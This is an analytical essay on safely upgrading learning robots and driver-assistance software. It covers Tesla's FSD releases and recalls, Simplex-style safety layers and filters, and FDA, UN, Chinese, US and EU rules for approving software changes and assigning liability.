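Tesla runs the largest experiment in learning from customers. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

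Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software, the first major version in about a year, on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that members of an Early Access Program got the first builds, with wide release due in December. These customers supervise the new software on ordinary roads. Tesla's fleet also supplies training data, and the new version uses the routes its drivers prefer to learn how to begin and end a trip.

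Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company hasn't defined a critical case or said what it compared. One of Tesla's self-driving leads wrote that drivers will struggle to feel the improvement during one trip because it emerges only across millions of miles. If so, drivers probably also wouldn't notice if a later update undid the improvement, which limits what those with early access can report.

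Tesla credits the gain to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images. It trained the encoder on millions of internet videos. If this is accurate, one of the largest safety gains Tesla has announced came mostly from data that any company could collect without putting a car on the road, which counts against the view that improvement depends on wide use. The humanoid robot Optimus uses the same encoder but, unlike a car, has no driver ready to brake.

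According to the release notes, the new version also monitors drivers less strictly in its faster driving profiles. Tesla relies on the driver to catch the software's errors, so the upgrade changes both the software and the safeguard against its mistakes.

Over twelve months, Tesla reported one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 660,164 miles for the average American driver and one per 2,031,221 miles for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. These figures predate version 15, and nobody has independently audited them. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) calls Tesla's statistics "misleading and incomplete".

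### FSD Beta 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of FSD Beta, as it then called the system, to its early-access customers. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), describes what followed. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the American car safety regulator.)

The car's computer has two chips, and one of them sleeps while the parked car is in certain standby modes. When the car woke, the new software could break communication between the two. Neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could output negative speeds for other vehicles. As a result, the car gave false collision warnings or braked suddenly, and a following driver could hit it.

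Complaints began on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the rest it disabled collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By that evening engineers had reproduced the fault, found the cause and written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the faulty release. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

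The first filing, which NHTSA received on 29 October, listed 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which had already been corrected. An amended filing in December raised the total to 11,728 and reported that every car had been corrected by 12 November. InsideEVs explains that the episode counts as a recall because NHTSA requires a recall notice even when a company fixes a safety defect over the network.

Supporters of early release can fairly cite the recall of 11,000 cars in a weekend as an example of their policy working, since few companies could have done it by any other means. But Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault within a day, so a bench test that put the computer to sleep and woke it again might well have caught it before release. Some cars also had no emergency braking for part of the weekend, because switching it off was a quick remedy.

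This fault was also unusually easy to notice, since the car chimed and braked for no reason. If the same error had made cars brake late for real obstacles, customers might not have noticed until somebody crashed. Even with obvious symptoms, Tesla got only about one report for every 300 cars, so a much smaller canary group could have missed the fault.

### How well the learning works

To learn from use, a company has to find the failures in its data and act on them. Federal investigations of FSD suggest that Tesla has often done this more slowly than it did with version 10.3.

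In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla FSD crashes in glare and other poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The investigation covers 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had identified nine crashes, including a fatal one on 28 November 2023. Seven months after the fatal crash, and one day after reporting it to NHTSA, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes as a result.

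A second investigation, which began in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Fortune (2023) had already reported a recall of all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, partly because of how the software behaved at intersections. NHTSA is now asking whether drivers have enough time to step in when the car moves suddenly, which they need if customers are to supervise the software. When NHTSA requested records, a keyword search left Tesla with 8,313 records that staff still had to check by hand, according to NHTSA's log of deadline extensions (2026).

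In Tesla's favour, several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted on the problem. Electrek counted three federal investigations of FSD under way in March 2026, the third into how Tesla reports crashes. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further deaths with one of Tesla's systems reportedly engaged, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. This evidence doesn't show that a particular upgrade caused a particular crash, but it does suggest that faults can stay in service for months or years even when a company has an enormous amount of data from use.

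### Where would the fault probability come from?

The decision rule requires a value for p, which is unknown for an untested upgrade. The company could estimate it from past releases, but by Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would need 59 comparable upgrades in a row without a serious fault to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such upgrades have one. If the upgrade is the first of its kind, the company has no comparable releases to use.

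The company could instead use a figure from other makers or ask its engineers, but other makers' robots and methods differ, and the engineers who built the upgrade probably think it works. The benefit g is uncertain too, since nobody has yet measured whether the upgrade prevents injuries. Testing is the obvious way to find out both numbers, so a company will usually need some test results before it can use the rule to justify skipping tests.

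### People who did not agree to take part

A Tesla owner who joins an early-access programme accepts some risk, at least on paper, but other people on the road have not agreed to any. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that in June a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. She was not a volunteer tester, though NHTSA is investigating the crash and the software's role is not yet clear.

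Supporters reasonably answer that nobody consents to human drivers either, and that asking each pedestrian for permission would protect nobody if an upgrade makes everyone safer. A delay also puts bystanders at risk, because they may be hurt by a fault that the new version would have removed.

That answer works only if the bystanders are likely to be safer. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths fall, but people who can't afford the ride are in more danger. He would therefore require that no identifiable group face a substantially higher risk, even if total deaths fall.

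The decision rule can take this into account if the company calculates it separately for each group. Suppose an upgrade prevents two passenger injuries a month, but a fault would mainly hurt pedestrians. For pedestrians g is zero, so the highest acceptable chance of a fault is also zero. The problem is worse with warehouse and home robots, because often nobody is supervising them. A person restocking shelves next to a robot arm didn't choose the upgrade and may not know about it.

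Most supporters of early release want to try an upgrade on some robots before sending it to all of them. Tesla starts with early-access customers, and Kalra and Paddock want pilot studies. Like a laboratory test, this first stage delays the upgrade for everyone else and catches some of the faults, but it also exposes people near the first robots to the faults it finds.

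## The case for a trusted safety layer instead of full retesting

Under both policies discussed so far, some people are the first to encounter an upgrade's faults, even if only a few customers and those nearby. Supporters of a trusted safety layer want to protect those people while the new software runs by placing a small, verified layer between it and the motors. Engineers check this layer once and keep it while they retrain the rest of the software.

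### Simplex

The idea is older than today's learned robots, and upgrades were its original purpose. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described software that lets engineers introduce a new controller while the system is running. They demonstrated it on a vapour deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Simplex has four parts:

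1. The untested controller is the upgrade. It does the full job, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. The fallback controller does less, perhaps only keeping the machine steady, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.
3. The *recoverable region* is the set of states (positions, speeds, angles) from which the fallback can bring the machine back without breaking a physical limit.
4. The switching rule compares the current state with that region many times a second. Near the edge it gives control to the fallback, and it returns control to the new software later.

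Lui Sha, one of Simplex's designers, made the general argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to Foo's slides on the paper, building a component in several different ways can make a system more or less reliable, and the key is a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

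### A cart and a pole

A cart that balances a pole is the standard small example, and *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers for one. Its state consists of the cart's position p and velocity v, the pole's tilt θ, and the rate ω at which the tilt changes. The cart must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre, and the tilt must stay below 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees.

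Write the four quantities as a column x. Engineers choose a four-by-four table of weights, P, and define the region as every state for which

xᵀPx ≤ 1

The left side multiplies the quantities together in pairs, weights each product and adds them all up, which gives a single score. The score is 0 when the cart is centred and the pole is upright and still. With the cart centred and motionless, Cao and colleagues' weights reduce it to

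28.27θ² + 11.63θω + 1.27ω²

The middle term is positive when the pole is falling further and negative when it is swinging back. The fallback takes over at a score of 0.6, which leaves some margin below 1.

| Cart position | Tilt (radians) | Tilt rate (radians per second) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.10 to the right | 0 | 0.28 | New controller stays in charge |
| Centre | 0.10 to the right | 0.25, falling further | 0.65 | Fallback takes over |
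| 0.08 m to the right | 0.10 to the right | 0 | 0.64 | Fallback takes over |
| 0.08 m to the left | 0.10 to the right | 0 | 0.10 | New controller stays in charge |
| Centre | 0.20 to the right | 0 | 1.13 | Outside the region |

The cart's position matters because the cart has to drive under the pole to catch it. If the cart is already right of centre and the pole leans right, catching the pole takes the cart towards the end of its track.

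The region must also fit inside the physical limits. The largest tilt in it is the square root of the third diagonal entry of P's inverse, which is about 0.80 radians, right at the limit. The largest distance from the centre, calculated the same way from the first entry, is 0.78 metres. With the paper's settings, a fallback that takes over at a score of 0.6 keeps the score below about 0.82 during the recovery, provided its model of the machine is accurate enough.

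Cao and colleagues used this design with a learned controller that kept training while it was in control. This is more extreme than an untested upgrade because the software kept changing with no tests in between. In simulation, they set the friction outside the range the controller had trained on. Without a fallback, the controller left the region whether or not it kept learning, but it never left when it had one.

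They then tested a real four-legged robot, ordering it to walk at 0.35 metres per second after training in simulation at 0.6. The pretrained controller was not reliably safe on its own. With the fallback, the robot stayed within its limits on height, speed and turning in every run they report, including the first.

The switching rule has a gap because it checks the current state but not the command the robot is about to carry out. Suppose the pole is still and tilted by 0.14 radians, which gives a score of 0.55. In the paper's linear model, one full-force push of 30 newtons in the wrong direction raises the score to about 2.5 in a thirtieth of a second, before the rule checks again. A trained controller would rarely push that way, but an upgrade with a flipped sign would do so routinely.

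### Run-time assurance and safety filters

Aviation engineers call the general approach *run-time assurance*. ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for using it to bound aircraft functions that are too complex to verify directly. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites Dunlap and colleagues (2023), who applied this kind of assurance argument to a neural network controller under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness handbook.

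On robots, the layer is often a *safety filter*, which checks each command before the robot carries it out and so can catch the wrong-way push. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) passes safe commands unchanged. If a command is unsafe, the filter searches for the nearest one that it rates as safe, and if it finds none, a fallback policy takes over.

However, both that filter and its fallback are learned, so the trusted part is no longer simple and much of the original argument for trusting it doesn't apply. The task policy also trains with the filter in place and learns to avoid triggering it. A new policy trained without the filter might trigger it constantly.

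*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs. Safety filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the robot moves, and they can make it chatter, which means it switches rapidly between commands. Simplex restricts the new controller to the region engineers can certify for the fallback, which may be much smaller than the region that is actually safe. In the cart example, with the cart centred and the pole still, the certified region ends at a tilt of 0.19 radians, although the physical limit is 0.8.

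Supporters have reduced this over-caution. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* does part of the calculation while the system runs, and more than doubles the verified region for a balancing pendulum. Jäger and colleagues switch between several fallback controllers and recalculate the region as conditions change. Their design kept mobile robots safe during injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

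*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses the problem of safety software sharing a computer with the software it guards. Its design reserves memory bandwidth and divides the processor's cache so that programs interfere less with each other. The paper tests this design on a rotating pendulum and a small rover.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents these layers as a complement to testing and verification rather than a replacement. In its scheme, tests supply the failure modes and thresholds that the monitor uses, so a company that stopped testing would no longer learn what to monitor.

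### When a new controller needs no new safety argument

The strict view's best objection was that a monitor's success against the old model's mistakes reveals little about how it will handle the new model's. Wan and colleagues work out when that objection fails. If engineers prove that the layer approves only safe commands, whatever controller sends them, then it doesn't matter which mistakes the new controller makes. The probability of a safety violation is at most

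Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the chance that the robot's true state ever falls outside the range that the layer has estimated for it. Σε is the sum over all time steps of the chance that the layer approves a command it should have ruled out for that range. η is the chance that the proof about the fallback fails in practice. No term describes the controller, so a company may retrain or replace it without a new safety argument, as long as the state estimate, the approval rule and the fallback stay the same. A bad controller causes interruptions and failed tasks, which don't hurt anyone but which the company still has to test for.

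The result is a theorem, and common designs don't meet its conditions. Many layers test one proposed command at a time and have a small chance, say 5%, of approving an unsafe one. If every proposal is unsafe and the controller keeps trying until one is approved, the chance of an unsafe command getting through is 40% after ten independent tries and 92% after fifty. An upgrade that only makes the controller retry more often would therefore make the robot less safe, even with the same layer. Wan and colleagues propose calculating the whole set of safe commands first and letting the controller choose from it. The controller must also have no way to bypass the layer, so a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence would break the guarantee.

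Poor sensors set a limit that no approval rule can beat. Suppose a robot's sensors give similar readings when an aisle is empty and when someone is standing behind a pallet in it. Let a be the chance that the layer allows full speed when the person is there, b the chance that it refuses full speed when the aisle is empty, and δ the difference between the two sets of readings, from 0 (identical) to 1 (never confused). Then

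a + b + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and a must not exceed 1%, b is at least 89%, so the robot will crawl through most empty aisles. The company can buy better sensors, keep people out of the aisle, or accept a speed that is safe whether or not the aisle is empty.

The exemption from retesting is also narrowest for the state estimate. If the safety layer uses a new perception model, its estimate changes and the company has to redo the safety argument. Many recent robots merge perception with the learned policy, so a company that wants to retrain the policy without redoing that argument has to give the layer its own perception model.

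### A shield that stopped the robot

The safety layer is also software, and it can be wrong. Qin and colleagues, who also tested a promotion gate and rollback, built a shield that screened every command to a simulated robot arm. It capped the arm's speed and kept it inside the workspace and out of a forbidden zone. They injected unsafe commands into 50 runs of each of six tasks, with the shield on and with it off.

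| Task | Violations, shield off | Violations, shield on | Commands replaced with zeros | Task success, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Nut assembly | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Place three objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

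With the shield, violations fell by 98 to 100% on five tasks and by 35% on the sixth, but task success was zero on all six. The zeros are weak evidence that the shield stops the robot from doing its tasks, because the robot had almost no success without it either, and four of the tasks used untrained, randomly initialised policies. The replaced commands are stronger evidence, because the shield prevented violations mostly by commanding the arm to do nothing.

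One defect was in the settings, which put the forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. The code added an 8-centimetre margin on every side, making the zone a 26-centimetre square that the arm had to pass through. Whenever the shield calculated that the arm was inside that square, it replaced the whole command with zeros, even if the command would have moved the arm out.

The other defect was in how the programs passed data to each other. In the original evaluation, the shield read the arm's position from a field that no program filled in. It got the default value, which was the exact centre of the forbidden zone, so it blocked every command wherever the arm really was. The runs in the table used the arm's true position, but the misplaced zone alone was enough to stop the arm from moving.

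The original acceptance test missed both defects because it recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. A motionless arm commits no violations, and a high count of blocked commands can make it look as if the shield is working. Qin and colleagues suggest two simple checks that would have caught the defects. The first runs a movement known to be good and confirms that the shield allows it. The second confirms that the position the shield receives matches the one the simulator reports.

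The shield also had narrower faults. On the two-arm task, it monitored only the first arm, so it failed to prevent most of the violations there. Its "force limit" was a second speed limit and did not measure force.

A supporter of safety layers can fairly reply that this shield was badly tested, and that a company needs to get its layer right only once. Both suggested checks take little effort. But the example shows that a low violation count is not enough reason to accept an upgrade. If a new policy triggers the layer ten times as often as the old one, the robot may become useless without any change in the violation count.

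### Hazards and assumptions outside the layer

A safety layer guards only against hazards that its developers programmed it to check for. A layer that limits speed and distance would not stop a disinfection robot from leaving its ultraviolet lamps on near a person. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for driving mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible. A car could pass all these checks and still enter a restricted area.

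Supporters answer that tests have the same weakness. Their stronger reply is that a layer's designers need to specify only the harm to prevent, not everything that might cause it. A layer that capped speed near people would have slowed the retrained warehouse arm even if nobody knew why it had sped up. It would also have worked if the cause had been a flipped sign or a corrupted setting.

An upgrade can also invalidate the safety layer's assumptions about the robot. The recoverable region depends on the robot's mass, friction and motor strength. If an update raises the permitted load from 3 kilograms to 5, the fallback may no longer be able to stop the arm from every state in the old region. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, acknowledges that the original Simplex design may not work if a physical failure changes how the system moves. Their version is meant to handle software and physical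 failures together.

The case for a safety layer also assumes that the backup controller can correct the robot's course in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for this correction. A two-second recovery may be fast enough for a chemical process but too slow for a robot arm when a person is walking towards it.

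Even so, checking these assumptions is much less work than retesting every task. For each upgrade, engineers ask whether it changes the robot's load, braking, sensing, timing or units, and redo the safety argument if it does. This is impact analysis again, on a much shorter list of dependencies. It works best when the safety layer runs on separate hardware with its own sensors, so that most upgrades can't affect it.

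### Robots that fall when they stop

A factory arm or a warehouse cart can simply brake and stay put as its fallback. A balancing robot cannot, because it needs its motors to stay upright. If the motor in the cart example loses power while the pole is motionless and tilted by 0.1 radians, then in the linear model the score passes 1 after about an eighth of a second and the tilt reaches its limit after about half a second. A humanoid is taller and topples more slowly, but without power its knees also fold, and it may land on the people working beside it. On a balancing robot, a shield that replaces whole commands with zeros could therefore cause an accident itself.

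The fallback for a balancing robot therefore has to keep controlling the body, for instance by taking a step, kneeling or sitting down. Such a fallback needs power, working motors and a good estimate of the robot's posture, and it is much harder to verify than a brake. Cao and colleagues' four-legged robot is the best evidence that such a fallback is possible, since its fallback used a physical model of the body and worked from the first run. But a four-legged robot carrying nothing is an easier case than a two-legged one holding a box next to a person.

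An upgrade to the balance software is the hardest case. If Figure retrains the neural network that balances its humanoid, it could keep the old network as the fallback, but a long service record does not provide the proof that Simplex requires. It could instead write a simpler controller, which would have to recover the robot's balance from any posture the new network left it in. A safety layer on a humanoid can do much to contain a faulty upgrade to grasping or planning, but until somebody verifies a fallback balance controller, an upgrade to balance needs the full set of staged tests.

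## The case for approving the change process in advance

All three policies described so far leave the company to judge its own upgrades. A regulator could review each release instead, but reviews can take months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Maestro surgical robot 88 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025) and took 267 days to review another, the AquaBeam (FDA, 2026). A company that retrains its model every month can't wait that long for each release.

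Some regulators therefore approve a maker's process for changing its software in advance. The maker describes what it expects to change and how it will test the result. Once the regulator accepts that description, the maker can release upgrades that fit it and pass the tests, without a new approval.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The clearest version is the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into American medical device law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a maker should submit for a device that uses AI, and FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

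1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, each specific enough to test. It also states how often updates will come, whether they install themselves, and whether every device gets the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The maker keeps the test data away from the people who train the model.
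3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol works as a promotion gate backed by a regulator. If a candidate misses its pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The FDA wants makers to compare each candidate upgrade with both the previous version and the original device, because small losses add up. Suppose a device detects 95% of emergencies, and each upgrade may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before it. After five upgrades, it could be down to 85% without failing a test. If the limit is instead 2 points below the original, every upgrade has to detect at least 93%.

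Makers also have to test features that the change might unintentionally affect, and where software drives hardware, they have to test what the hardware does. Under a plan like this, the team that retrained its warehouse arm to drop fewer bags would also have measured the arm's speed, if speed was one of the arm's specifications.

A plan can't cover changes to what a device is for, and the FDA thinks most changes to the patients or conditions the device treats are also unsuitable. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists fixes for safety problems and recalls among the exclusions. King & Spalding, a law firm, quotes the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, which would limit a plan to "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

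The FDA's guidance gives a hypothetical example of what an approved plan does and doesn't cover. Hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software and release the new version if it gives fewer false alarms and still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the maker finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins, it needs a new approval to offer the software for that purpose, because the plan has no test for prediction.

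The plan is binding once the FDA has authorised it. A maker will probably need a new approval before releasing a significant change outside the plan, and the agency can seize devices or go to court to enforce this. The guidance covers rollback only briefly, in an appendix question about whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable".

### A surgical robot with an approved plan

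Maestro is a robot with two arms that hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot feature recognises instruments in the camera's picture and, when the surgeon asks, moves the camera to follow one. The plan that the FDA cleared in June 2025 lets the maker, Moon Surgical, change the recognition model in two ways. Moon may retrain it on new data to improve its accuracy on the types of instrument it already recognises and to cover more brands. It may also add one new type, the cautery hook, which cuts and seals tissue with heat.

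Each new model has to pass the same tests as the old one, with equivalent performance measures. For the original model, Moon used separate videos that included brands the model had never seen. It required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to meet the specification, so a lucky average on a few videos wouldn't have been enough. A Moon employee installs each new version, and users get a release note and a new manual. Neither the public summary nor Waymo's account of its release criteria includes the pass marks.

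This is a cautious use of advance approval, because the plan covers one perception model and doesn't let Moon retrain the software that moves the arms. The machine also has separate limits on speed, acceleration, current and torque, and brakes that engage if the power fails. These act as something like a trusted safety layer, limiting the harm if the perception model is wrong.

Plans are optional, and other surgical robots don't have them. FDA records show no plan for the da Vinci SP (FDA, 2025) or the Versius Plus (FDA, 2025), both cleared in December 2025, or for the AquaBeam. Their makers must decide for each software change whether it needs a new application.

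### The UN's rules for cars

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and many other countries need approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. UN Regulation 156 extends that system to software updates. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to Lexploria's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* gives its scope as road vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles, so a warehouse cart or a humanoid robot falls outside it.

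The regulation requires a *software update management system*, a set of company procedures that an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. The maker has to know which software versions each vehicle runs, check that an update is compatible with them, and record whether the update affects any approved system. According to the software company itemis, makers have to do this for every update, including those that a workshop installs by cable. If an update affects the approval, the maker asks the authority to extend it. Otherwise, the maker can release the update.

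UL notes that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails. In the regulation, a failed update means a failed or interrupted installation, and the maker may instead put the vehicle into a safe state. A car that installs its update correctly and then brakes late would not count as having had a failed update. ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, gives engineers more detail on preparing updates, matching them to vehicles and running the release campaign. It also deals mainly with delivering the right software properly, and doesn't set a level of driving performance.

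The newer UN rules on automated driving do address performance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. Makers need a safety management system and, as under UL 4600, a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the evidence behind the safety case: simulation, track tests and tests on real roads before release, and monitoring and reporting afterwards.

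The rules exist as two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. The other is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about half a year after adoption, so in December 2026 nobody has experience of upgrades under these rules. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of a framework that will have to evolve, and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

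Governments don't entirely trust each other's process approvals. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, at a UN meeting on Regulation 156 and its sister regulation on cybersecurity, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of management-system certificates from other countries. An authority can test a car that another country has approved more easily than it can check from abroad whether a company follows its own procedures.

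### China's filings and permits

In China, how much scrutiny an update needs depends on what it changes. On 25 February 2025, the country's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars, which the law firm CMS summarises in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

| What the over-the-air update does | What the maker needs |
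|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main registered parameters unchanged | A filing with the authorities |
| Changes those parameters | A product change permit and a filing |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | A permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Removes a defect | A recall, and an immediate stop to making and selling the defective cars |

The registered parameters now include details of driver assistance and sensing, so fewer changes to those systems count as minor. The owner must also agree before the car installs anything. The notice sets no penalties of its own, and CMS expects authorities to rely on fines in older laws.

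The row on defects covers a problem specific to software. A carmaker that fixes a dangerous fault overnight and calls the fix an improvement may never have to admit the fault existed. Insurance Journal's *China's EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) gives this as the reason China requires approval for updates related to autonomous driving. The highway assistance in Xiaomi's SU7 electric car could warn drivers too late or perform inadequately in extreme situations, and Xiaomi issued an update to 116,887 cars as a formal recall.

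Carmakers carried out 13 of China's 190 vehicle recalls in 2025 by over-the-air update, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Those 13 covered 1.756 million of the 6.846 million recalled vehicles. They averaged about 135,000 vehicles each, compared with about 29,000 for the other recalls, probably in part because a software fault affects every car running the same version.

China has tightened the rules further since the notice. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, along with a recommended standard for recalls carried out by software update, according to the *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026*. Draft rules from August 2025 would also forbid over-the-air upgrades that have not been filed in advance (Ge 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*).

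### Recall after the fact in the United States

American regulators do not approve cars or their software updates in advance. The maker certifies that its cars meet federal standards. If it later finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free. Tesla could therefore release FSD Beta 10.3 without prior approval, and NHTSA received a recall filing six days later.

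Other robots face even less federal scrutiny before release. A company generally has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a home robot has a dangerous defect. The workplace safety regulator has no standard specific to robots, so it relies on employers' more general duties.

| System | What the maker must show before an upgrade | Who decides on the release | What happens afterwards |
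|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | That the change is in the plan and has passed the agreed tests | The maker, within a plan the FDA has approved | Monitoring, and enforcement if the maker departs from the plan |
| UN Regulation 156 | Whether the update affects an approved system | The maker, or the authority if the approval is affected | The maker must renew its certificate within three years |
| UN automated driving rules | A safety case with simulation, track and road tests | The authority, for changes that affect the approval | Monitoring and reports |
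| China | A filing, and test evidence where it needs a permit | The authorities for larger changes, otherwise the maker | Accident reports and recalls |
| US cars | Nothing to the regulator | The maker | Defect reports and recalls |

Of the five systems, the American one is the quickest for an urgent fix, but it is also the only one in which the regulator may first hear of a bad upgrade from people the upgrade has injured. The maker decides on each release under both the American system and the FDA's plan, but under the plan it has already committed to tests that the upgrade must pass.

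### "Substantial modification" in EU law

The European Union reaches a similar result through its definition of *substantial modification*. A robot that has been through its legal safety assessment needs another one only after such a modification, and under the two most relevant laws, a change the maker planned for generally doesn't count as one.

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to an AI system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

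This is close to the FDA's plan, except that for many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the list of planned changes may have had no outside approval. Under Article 25, a customer can also take on the provider's duties. A warehouse company becomes the provider, for example, if it substantially modifies a high-risk robot model by retraining it on its own data.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Robot makers need to check the amended Annex I before relying on Article 43(4), because negotiators discussed whether the AI Act should apply to machinery directly or only through machinery's own law.

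That law is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots. Its Article 3(16) includes changes made "by physical or digital means", so software counts. To be substantial, a change must meet three conditions:

- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

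Nobody planned for the warehouse arm to speed up, and tripling its stopping distance clearly increases the risk. But if the company only has to redraw the zones of an existing laser scanner, a lawyer could argue that the last condition isn't met. If it has to install a second scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the change is probably substantial, even though the danger to the person restocking shelves is the same.

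The maker's general duty to sell safe machines still applies, and the regulation has some useful requirements for software. A machine must log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. Outside assessment is compulsory where machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. This requirement usually doesn't apply to a learned grasping policy backed by a conventional speed limiter.

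Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which mostly applies from 11 December 2027, makers will have to supply urgent security fixes without delay and, where technically feasible, separately from updates that change what the product does. Separating them makes the one-day test of a security patch more realistic, because engineers don't have to test a new grasping model at the same time.

### Who pays when an upgrade injures someone

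The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds the maker liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the maker wasn't negligent. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, though courts can presume some of this in difficult cases.

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

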